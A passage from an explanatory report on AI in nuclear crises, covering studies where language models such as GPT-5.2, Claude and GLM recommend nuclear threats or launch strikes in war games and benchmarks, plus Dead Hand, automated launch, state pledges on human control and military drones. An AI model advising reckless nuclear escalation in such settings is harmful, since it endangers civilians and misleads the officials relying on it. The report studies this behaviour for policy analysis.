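The advice varied widely depending on which country it was for. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and use made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan, 17 per cent for Russia and France, and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option for North Korea in 55 per cent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. In a small sample of answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. But an American analyst who asks a model to predict North Korea's next move may get an answer based on the country's public image rather than its leader's likely behaviour, and overestimate the danger.

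Adding pressure to the wording had a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear change for the other five models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a stronger pattern in a game about Greenland's sovereignty, where all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

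A model that is cautious in a crisis may be less cautious on other questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it advised against cooperating in 54 per cent of its answers on arms control. Every model almost always advised states without nuclear weapons against building them.

### Why the two studies give different impressions

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which can appear reckless or restrained depending on what the researcher asks it to do. It reached Payne's tactical-use level in every game with a deadline, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation answers for Jensen and colleagues. In a third test, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), it launched a nuclear attack in at least 93 per cent of runs. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win, that launching would bring immediate victory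 and that the enemy could not retaliate, and did not mention civilians.

Part of the gap arises because Payne's study counts whole games, while the benchmark counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 15 per cent chance of being a nuclear threat, the rate among GPT-5.2's benchmark answers, 99 per cent of games would include a threat. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being nuclear use, only about 27 per cent of games would include nuclear use. Repetition can therefore explain why almost all of Payne's games included threats, but not why nuclear use was so common. The rewards for escalating and the way each side responded to the other's moves probably explain much of the rest.

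The benchmark has the opposite weakness, because a model that answers only once never has to respond to an enemy that has rejected its threat, which is when a real government would be most tempted to go further. The fixed options also exclude much of what diplomats do, such as holding private talks or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. The alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or conditional versions of them.

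Language can also affect what a model advises, though Jensen and colleagues tested only English. In one of Touchent's scenarios, the model's side is already winning and does not need to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched an attack in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Telling the model to reason in Japanese reduced launches even when the prompt was in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may be responsible. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese, the languages that Russian and Chinese staffs would presumably use.

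### Models, people and real staffs

Neither study had human players, so neither can establish whether models are more warlike than people. Payne contrasts his results with the fact that no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945. But leaders in real crises faced real deaths, and League and Dawson note that games also push human players towards action. A fairer test would give people the same briefings and scoring as the models.

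Solopova, Skorik and colleagues come closer to this in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), although their crises were not specifically nuclear. They gave six models the briefings and options that groups of graduate students in the United States had received in four exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Random picks from the three to six options available for each choice would have matched 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions as the crises went on, and the students were more severe than some models and less severe than others. However, students are a poor substitute for a president's advisers, and the study compared only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second.

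None of these experiments shows how a current model would behave when used by a real military staff. Developers have released more capable models since the ones Payne tested, and a military would add its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from two interventions that needed little expertise and were meant to limit escalation over a simulated 14 days. These results came from only one small model, which had no safety training.

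People would also review the advice and might reject every reckless suggestion, but recommendations are harder to review than facts. The officers who rechecked the report on the Chinese ship could compare it with the underlying intelligence, whereas no document shows whether a nuclear threat would make an enemy back down. Researchers could test whether officers reject reckless advice by giving some teams a model and others none, and comparing what they recommend in the same crisis. League and Dawson want studies of teams that combine people and models, but warn that few institutions have the computing power, classified information and access to senior leaders that their research programme would need.

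## Why would a state automate nuclear launch, and what have states promised?

An automated launch system would fire once its sensors detected certain conditions, without giving an officer the chance to refuse, as one could refuse a chatbot's advice. No state has acknowledged building a fully automatic system, although the Soviet Union came close to building one. A government might want such a system to guarantee retaliation even if an attack kills its leaders, or to make a threat believable by removing its own option to back down.

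### Perimeter

Even if most of a state's missiles survived an attack, their crews would need an authorised order to fire them. An enemy might therefore attempt a decapitation strike, which targets the state's leaders and the communication links that carry their orders.

The Soviet answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. According to public histories, Perimeter entered service in 1985, and the duty officers would have launched special missiles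 that flew over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving forces.

Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. Machines assessed whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders were alive, and a person decided whether to fire. But an officer alone in a bunker would have had little information with which to question the machines' assessment, and automation bias would have made the officer more likely to accept it.

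Perimeter also waited for explosions, so a false satellite alarm like the one in 1983 could not have satisfied its conditions. This made the system stabilising in one respect, since a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching on it. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly deter American leaders, though it could reassure Soviet ones.

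Perimeter's current status is uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. It is not publicly known whether Russia has added newer AI to it.

### The case for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could arrive with so little warning that a president might die, or lose contact with the forces, before giving an order. In their view, an automated system with responses chosen in advance would convince an enemy that striking Washington first could not prevent retaliation.

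Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, estimates that missiles able to manoeuvre around sensors could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This gives some support to the argument for automating launch, but automation suits the United States badly because an enemy that destroyed Washington would still face American missile submarines. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, the United States does not need an automated chain of command but Russia does. Britain prepares for decapitation without automation by having its prime minister leave sealed instructions aboard each missile submarine, for the commander to open if the government has been destroyed.

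A system built to beat short warning times might have to respond before the warheads landed. Unlike Perimeter, it would then have to act on warning data, which includes false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz add that an enemy might hack the system to stop it from retaliating or to start a war between two of the enemy's rivals. They also point to software failures in less dangerous settings, such as the flight-control program behind fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

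A simple inequality shows how reliable an automated system would have to be. It lowers the overall risk of nuclear war only if

f < a × r

where f is the yearly chance that it launches by mistake, a is the yearly chance of a decapitating attack without it, and r is the share of those attacks that it would deter. If a is one in 1,000 and r is a half, the system must launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. Testers would need about 6,000 years of faultless operation to be 95 per cent sure of that. For a state with a secure second strike, r is close to zero, because its rivals already expect retaliation, and almost any risk of error is too much. A state with a few exposed launchers and one leader who gives all the orders might put r much higher.

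The government could keep the system off except in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, so that it would run for days instead of years. But false alarms also become more common in a crisis.

### A threat that nobody can call off

Governments find it hard to threaten another nuclear power convincingly, because carrying out the threat would invite a devastating reply. Political scientists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can then avoid a crash. Leaders can limit their own choices in milder ways, such as making public threats, keeping forces on high alert or giving junior officers launch authority, but a person might still refuse to fire. A computer would not hold back because of the risk of retaliation unless its programmers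 had instructed it to take the consequences into account.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry most that a government might use such a system for conquest. It could seize territory and announce that any attempt to retake it would trigger a nuclear strike. Similar attempts without automation have gone badly. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

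They tested the idea in three experiments in Britain, registering their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

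In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz also specified in the text whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the other two experiments because a real system might let a person override it. The table shows the effect of automation.

| | Public, first experiment | Public, second experiment | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
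| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Was the threat more believable? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Were people more willing to back down? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did an accident seem likelier? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Automation did not make people want more military spending or a firmer commitment to Britain's own nuclear weapons, so the threat had none of the longer-term disadvantages for Russia that Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

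The results from Parliament are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. Members were less willing to fight when the threat was automated, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving way to an unprecedented machine. The result could also be due to chance. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten people, and with three outcomes tested, one result of this strength is suggestive but not firm.

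The experiments also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing an enemy that the system is switched on. Participants learned that from a trusted source. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge how difficult it would be for a real government to persuade its enemy. No state would hand over the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, leaders also have a reason to bluff, and their rivals know it. The claim would be more plausible from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a government that is losing a war and has little left to lose. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a modest chance that the system is real could make an enemy hesitate.

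Something close to this kind of threat has occurred once, in July 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand during an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump replied by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. The reminder did not ease tensions, but this is weak evidence because Medvedev had made no specific demand.

### Credibility and accidents

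Automation raised the perceived chance of an accident about as much as it raised the credibility of the threat. A government has reason to back down only if doing so makes an attack less likely. Suppose NATO leaders put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 40 per cent if they intervene and 10 per cent if they hold back, so that holding back lowers the risk by 30 points. If automation adds the 12 and 13 points from the first experiment, the chances become 52 and 23 per cent, and holding back lowers the risk by 29 points. NATO would face a greater risk of attack either way, but would have no stronger reason to hold back.

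Participants evidently did not reason this way, or they assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident may itself encourage a target to back down. But it could also lead the target to attack the launch system, especially if the target's leaders expected Russia to keep the system running for months.

The state making the threat would face the same danger. Its own sensors might mistake an exercise for an intervention, and it would then suffer the retaliation it had counted on avoiding. Singer doubts that any government would go this far, mainly because, he argues, politicians who trust their own judgement would never give up the most important decision of their lives. He thinks authoritarian leaders would be the least willing. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI products, none of which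 were for nuclear decisions.

This account explains ordinary conditions well, but it is less convincing for a leader who expects to be killed and so will lose control anyway. Soviet leaders were confident in their own judgement, and they still built Perimeter. But they left the last step to a human officer, which suggests that Singer is right about how reluctant leaders are to trust a machine with it.

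### Who has promised what

The first official promise about AI and nuclear launch appeared in America's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. A year earlier, an American commission on AI had recommended restrictions on using AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who then worked at the White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that defence officials found the idea odd when he suggested a similar pledge. He said it got into the review partly because they had "bigger fish to fry". The review promises that a human will stay "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

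Britain and France adopted similar language the same year. The table gives the positions of all nine states and draws mainly on *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI study of official statements.

| State | Position on human control of nuclear use | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 posture review; 2024 statement with China; 2025 defence act | Informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out |
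| Britain and France | 2022 paper for an NPT review conference | Actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* of a 2024 summit on military AI | Much the same as the British and French wording |
| Russia | No clear official position | A commander has called replacing humans in the decision "currently impractical" |
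| India | No clear official position | Retired officers have argued for human oversight |
| Israel | No clear official position | It does not acknowledge having the weapons |
| North Korea | No clear official position | A 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system |

By this count, five of the nine states have made a commitment about nuclear weapons. Including a remark by Russia's Karakaev would make six, and including general statements about military AI would raise the count further. Karakaev said in December 2024 that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention" because of their power, but he used the word "currently", which leaves Russia free to change its position. North Korea's law may refer to orders given in advance to military officers, with no computer involved.

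The states with the strongest motives to automate have promised the least. Russia already has a semi-automatic system, and North Korea has reason to fear that an attack would begin with a strike on its leader. The United States, Britain and France give up little by making the pledge, because their submarines already guarantee retaliation.

China made its commitment in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had worked on this for about two years. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms-control official, would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. McGuire noted that China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. But Singer thinks the two leaders agreed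 easily because neither would have considered giving up that control.

The United States has also put the principle into law. According to Singer, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Only Congress can repeal a statute, so this commitment is harder to undo than one in a posture review, which a president can replace alone. But Singer accepts that governments can ignore laws, and a court could do little to enforce one during a missile attack.

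Multilateral diplomacy has moved more slowly. The United States wanted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in a 2023 political declaration on military AI, but dropped it when it sought other governments' support. Su and colleagues explain that officials from some states without nuclear weapons feared the sentence would make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. In papers for the 2026 NPT review conference, groups of these states raised concerns beyond the launch decision, including design flaws, biased data and faster escalation. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control of command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

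That same month China published its arms-control white paper, which returned to broader wording about keeping military AI under human control. The distinction has mattered in China's talks with the Trump administration. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists what Trump and Xi agreed on during Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. The list includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but it doesn't mention human control.

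The subject came up again when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. The agreement appeared in no written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has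 explained how the understanding would work.

A nuclear launch is plainly a major military action, so the Shenzhen formula would seem to include it. But the earlier statement, from 2024, named nuclear weapons and appeared in both governments' published accounts, so it would be easier to rely on if the two governments later disagreed about what they had promised.

### What the pledges leave open

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise while relying on AI to interpret the warning data, estimate the enemy's intentions and rank the options. The 2022 American wording also covers actions that inform the decision, but it sets no minimum for human involvement, so an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a machine's summary would arguably meet that standard.

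The current head of US Strategic Command said in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball published by the Arms Control Association. The commander was referring to the analysis of large amounts of data, which the pledge allows. McGuire thinks the pledge is right to allow this. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because AI could greatly improve early warning, but he would keep AI out of the launch decision itself.

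The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes the opposing case. If leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up a crisis until people cannot keep up without it, it is unclear how much control they really have. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship supports this, because people made every decision and still nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake.

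The pledges are also vague about what happens after the first launch. The American text covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, which may not include every decision in between. Vaddi describes a president who approves an overall plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces but not each strike, because autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the individual targets. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way, and Vaddi was looking about 30 years ahead. McGuire insists that a human decide on the first use, but assumes that leaders will delegate many decisions after that, perhaps some of them to AI.

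Perimeter might pass the test because a human officer gives the final order, so Russia could endorse the 2024 statement without dismantling anything. Critics would reply that the officer acts only because a machine has determined that the leaders are dead. Governments have not settled such cases because they do not share a definition of human control. Some take it to mean that a person must approve each action ("in the loop"), and others that a person can step in to stop it ("on the loop"). In UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected any discussion of the "forms and degrees" of human involvement. The United States prefers the term "human judgement" there, and applies the stricter standard only to nuclear weapons.

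### Could anyone check?

Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard to verify, and perhaps impossible. Satellites cannot show what a command centre's software will do. Inspectors who watched two officers turn their keys in an exercise would learn that people can send the launch order, but not whether software can also send it. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors had left.

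A government cannot easily prove that it has automated its nuclear forces when it wants to frighten an enemy, or that it has not when it wants to reassure one. Russia may find this uncertainty useful, since it can allude to Dead Hand without revealing what the system now does.

Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding agreement among more nuclear-armed states, written into each one's domestic law, because breaking a formal promise has worse consequences for a state than breaking an informal one. They also suggest that governments announce in advance that they will sanction any state caught building such a system. Catching one would depend on spies and intercepted messages. States could make secret automation harder by requiring codes that only people hold. Engineers would then have to alter equipment throughout the force, so more people would know about it.

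A state can also examine its own forces. The United States carried out a fail-safe review, which looked for ways its weapons might go off by accident or without authority, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to do the same with AI in mind. A government could publish some of its conclusions without revealing any code. Rivals would have to trust the published version, but the review would at least have engineers look for places where software had replaced a person without anyone noticing.

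Removing a state's motive to automate nuclear launch may work better than inspecting for automated systems. Even a thorough inspection might miss a system that its owner kept switched off until a crisis, as the Soviet Union could do with Perimeter. A state has little need for a dead hand if it is confident that its submarines or hidden launchers would survive an attack and that somebody would remain to command them. However, this confidence would not restrain a government that wanted automation for blackmail, and rivals would have to accept that each other's weapons are safe from attack.

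## What do uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons offer a nuclear-armed state?

Uncrewed vehicles can go on missions that are too long or too dangerous for people. Nuclear-armed states want them to carry nuclear weapons, support conventional forces, and watch or attack a rival's nuclear forces. Many of the vehicles in service still depend on a human pilot who controls them by radio. Autonomy means software takes over some of the pilot's tasks, and the strategic effects depend a good deal on which tasks it takes over.

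### What autonomy adds

| Type of control | Who steers | Who picks the target | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | A person | The vehicle crashes, drifts or turns back |
| Autonomous movement | Software | A person | It continues along its route |
| Autonomous attack | Software | Software, within limits that people set | It can finish the attack |

Autonomous attack does not require modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that switches on. Modern recognition software extends autonomous attack to targets that give off no signal, such as a parked lorry.

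Enemies can easily jam satellite navigation because its signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. A vehicle can instead carry an inertial system, which measures every acceleration and turn and adds them up to estimate its position. Small errors accumulate, so the vehicle has to correct this estimate from time to time. Software can do this by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, or sonar readings with a map of the seabed.

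Recognition software matters most in the last seconds of an attack, when jamming or low ground often cuts the link to the pilot. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), a neural network aboard some Ukrainian drones compares an object's shape, surface and engine heat to tell real equipment from decoys. Other software plans a route around Russian air defences before take-off.

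Vehicles that share what they have seen can also divide up the work. Ten drones that can each search a tenth of an area will cover all of it if they coordinate, but only about 65 per cent on average if each picks its tenth at random. A coordinated group, or swarm, can reassign the work of a drone that the enemy shoots down. However, drones running the same recognition model may all mistake the same decoy for a missile launcher.

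### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean and destroy targets on an enemy's coast. It has a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). Russian leaders have long believed that American missile defences could weaken their ability to retaliate, and a torpedo passes underneath them.

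Russia has tested Poseidon but probably hasn't put it into service. President Vladimir Putin said a submarine launched one in October 2025 and its reactor ran for a time. The American Defense Intelligence Agency also says Russia tested it that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) did not believe it was operational as of March, and gave 2027 as the scheduled delivery date. In July, Putin said Russia was working to put it on combat duty, according to Sputnik's *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026).

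The *Belgorod*, a submarine that can carry Poseidon, joined the Russian navy in 2022. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of a new class, began sea trials in August 2026, according to Russian military blogs. ifeng's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026) cites experts in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* who expect the navy to receive the *Khabarovsk* within a year or two and to have Poseidon on duty before 2030. The 2030 date seems safer, since the *Khabarovsk* was originally due in 2020.

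Little is publicly known about Poseidon's software. Reaching a coastal city would not require advanced AI, because the city does not move, but the torpedo would need accurate navigation. If its inertial system drifted by one kilometre an hour, it would be more than 80 kilometres off course after 10,000 kilometres, unless it could correct the error. Russian experts also say that Poseidon could attack groups of warships. That would be much harder, because it would have to find ships that had moved since its launch and tell them apart from other vessels.

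Recalling Poseidon would be difficult because seawater blocks most radio waves. Very low frequencies reach only tens of metres down, and the even lower frequencies that go deeper carry very little information. A bomber crew, by contrast, could turn back on a radio order. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it arrives within about half an hour. At its reported top speed of about 120 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take three and a half days to travel 10,000 kilometres, and in that time governments could discover that an alarm was false or agree to a ceasefire.

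Russia could program Poseidon to rise at set times and listen for a recall signal, but this might reveal its position, and an enemy might fake the signal. Russia could also set the torpedo to turn back unless it received a new order to continue. But an enemy could then stop it by destroying the transmitter, which would defeat the purpose of a weapon meant to retaliate after an attack on Russia's leaders and command posts.

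Poseidon is too slow for a surprise attack on American missiles, so it does little to threaten the American second strike. But General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, testified in 2025 that Russia's new systems, "if fielded", would severely challenge his ability to detect an attack and identify it. The military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told *Izvestia* that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal to start. A nuclear weapon left waiting in the ocean would have no guards, and an enemy that found it could disable or steal it without killing anyone.

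Despite these risks, Poseidon adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia already deploys nearly 1,600 warheads on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. An expert quoted by the *Barents Observer*, a Norwegian newspaper, called Poseidon primarily a psychological weapon.

Jill Hruby argued in a 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that fully autonomous nuclear weapons were highly risky, because software could not reliably identify objects, plan routes without satellite navigation or resist cyberattacks. She proposed a ban until the technology was better understood and proven. Object recognition and navigation have improved since then, but better software would not solve the problem of recalling a weapon after launch, which comes mostly from the water and the length of the journey.

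### Combat drones and the new American command

The combat drones that the United States, China and India are developing have mainly conventional roles. The American XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small jet, and the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, have both flown under AI control. Saalman lists both among the systems that could accompany and support nuclear forces. China has the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, and India is developing a similar aircraft called Ghatak. These drones could fly ahead of a bomber to jam radars or draw fire, improving its chance of reaching its target. That would strengthen a second strike, but also a first strike.

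Drones could also shorten the time between finding a mobile missile launcher and hitting it. If a drone is already circling two minutes away, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can be anywhere in an area of about 9 square kilometres when the drone arrives. For a missile that takes half an hour, the area is nearly 2,000 square kilometres. A drone with its own recognition software could search the smaller area without waiting for instructions. But the attacker would first have to get drones deep inside Russia or China and keep them flying in defended airspace, near most of the launchers at once.

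The United States is reorganising its forces to use far more uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It will buy drones and robots for all the armed services and have the people who use them work directly with the companies that build them. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, requires the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should begin work by 1 October 2027.

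Congress has not yet decided the command's powers or funding. The idea has support in Congress, as *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a Senate committee proposed a similar command in June. But *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the new command's start-up funding depends on a bill that may not pass. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

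The Pentagon's budget proposal includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub-unified command*. The $54 billion is about four times the Pentagon's fiscal year 2026 request for autonomous systems, although the two requests may not cover the same things.

Hegseth has not announced a nuclear role for the command. It could still affect nuclear forces, because American drones sent against China's conventional missiles might also destroy nuclear ones.

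### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine showed that a state without nuclear weapons could use drones to destroy part of a large nuclear arsenal. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled 150 small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins carried on lorries, according to the agency's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that 117 of them took off near the airfields they were targeting. Because the drones were launched inside Russia, they did not have to cross its border defences.

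Ukraine said that it had hit 41 aircraft and eliminated 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers, according to the Polish research institute OSW. Satellite images support a smaller number. Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95 heavy bombers and four Tu-22M3 medium bombers destroyed, and report damage to another Tu-95. The counts differ partly because Ukraine included every aircraft hit, including at least one radar plane. The seven Tu-95s still made up about a tenth of Russia's heavy bombers, and Russia builds replacements slowly. It was due to receive four modernised Tu-160 bombers in 2025 but had received only two by early January 2026.

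People probably controlled most of the attack. The Wall Street Journal reported that pilots in Kyiv steered the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, and SBU sources told the Kyiv Post that operators flew them remotely in real time. The defence publisher Janes thinks operators likely took manual control near the targets. The drones also used ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software popular with hobbyists, which kept them on course when the signal dropped.

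The SBU said the operation combined AI algorithms with "manual operator intervention", and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, according to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025). That could mean little more than an autopilot flying between programmed points. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine had trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would strike the planes' weak spots.

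The drones' hardware doesn't show how much they did autonomously. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, says they reportedly carried a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a business card. It could handle the mobile connection and remote control, and may also have run a recognition model. There is good evidence that the drones moved autonomously, weaker evidence that software guided them to a weak spot on an aircraft, and no evidence that they decided by themselves which aircraft to attack.

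Russia's missile submarines and silo missiles were unharmed, so its second strike remained secure. Bombers parked in the open are much easier for a small drone to destroy than missiles under heavy silo lids. Only about 200 of the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads Russia deploys are at bomber bases, and its bombers do not normally have nuclear weapons on board. The same attack on a state that relied mainly on aircraft for retaliation would have been far more serious.

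Russia's published nuclear policy made the attack riskier than this suggests. The 2024 version allows a nuclear response to attacks on important military sites if losing them would disrupt nuclear retaliation. It also covers a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border, but the Ukrainian drones took off inside Russia. Putin did not use nuclear weapons, and he had little military reason to, because Russia had lost some bombers but the rest of its arsenal was intact. A larger attack, or one during a war with NATO, might have looked like the start of an attempt to destroy Russia's nuclear forces.

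Russia responded partly by moving its aircraft. Most of the Tu-95s that Kristensen and colleagues can see in satellite images are now at Ukrainka in the far east, while the Tu-160s are scattered among several bases. Russia has also reportedly put up anti-drone nets at a nuclear submarine base in Kamchatka. Gathering the Tu-95s at one distant base protects them from drones launched in Ukraine, but it would leave them more exposed to another attack by drones launched from a lorry near the airfield.

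### Following submarines with underwater vehicles

Uncrewed vehicles might follow missile submarines out of port, as American submarines did during the Cold War. In 2016 DARPA launched *Sea Hunter*, a 40-metre uncrewed ship meant to follow quiet diesel submarines for months. A surface ship is easy to see, so the submarine's owner could block its path or send aircraft to drive it off.

Underwater vehicles are harder to notice, but most run on batteries, which limits their energy. The power needed to move through water rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the distance a vehicle can travel on one charge falls roughly with the square. A vehicle that can go 1,000 kilometres at 3 knots could go only about 110 kilometres at 9 knots, and would use up its charge in less than seven hours. A nuclear submarine can keep up 9 knots for weeks. A chain of vehicles could take turns following the submarine,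 but each would have to find it again and pass on its position through water, which carries little data.

Underwater vehicles can protect submarines too. Saalman reports that India has worked on vehicles for decoy missions as well as surveillance and attack. A missile submarine could release several decoys that imitate its sound, so that a pursuer follows one of them instead. The head of the bureau that designs Russia's submarines said in 2024 that the next generation would focus on robotics and be able to disorient enemy forces.

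### Does losing a drone cause less escalation?

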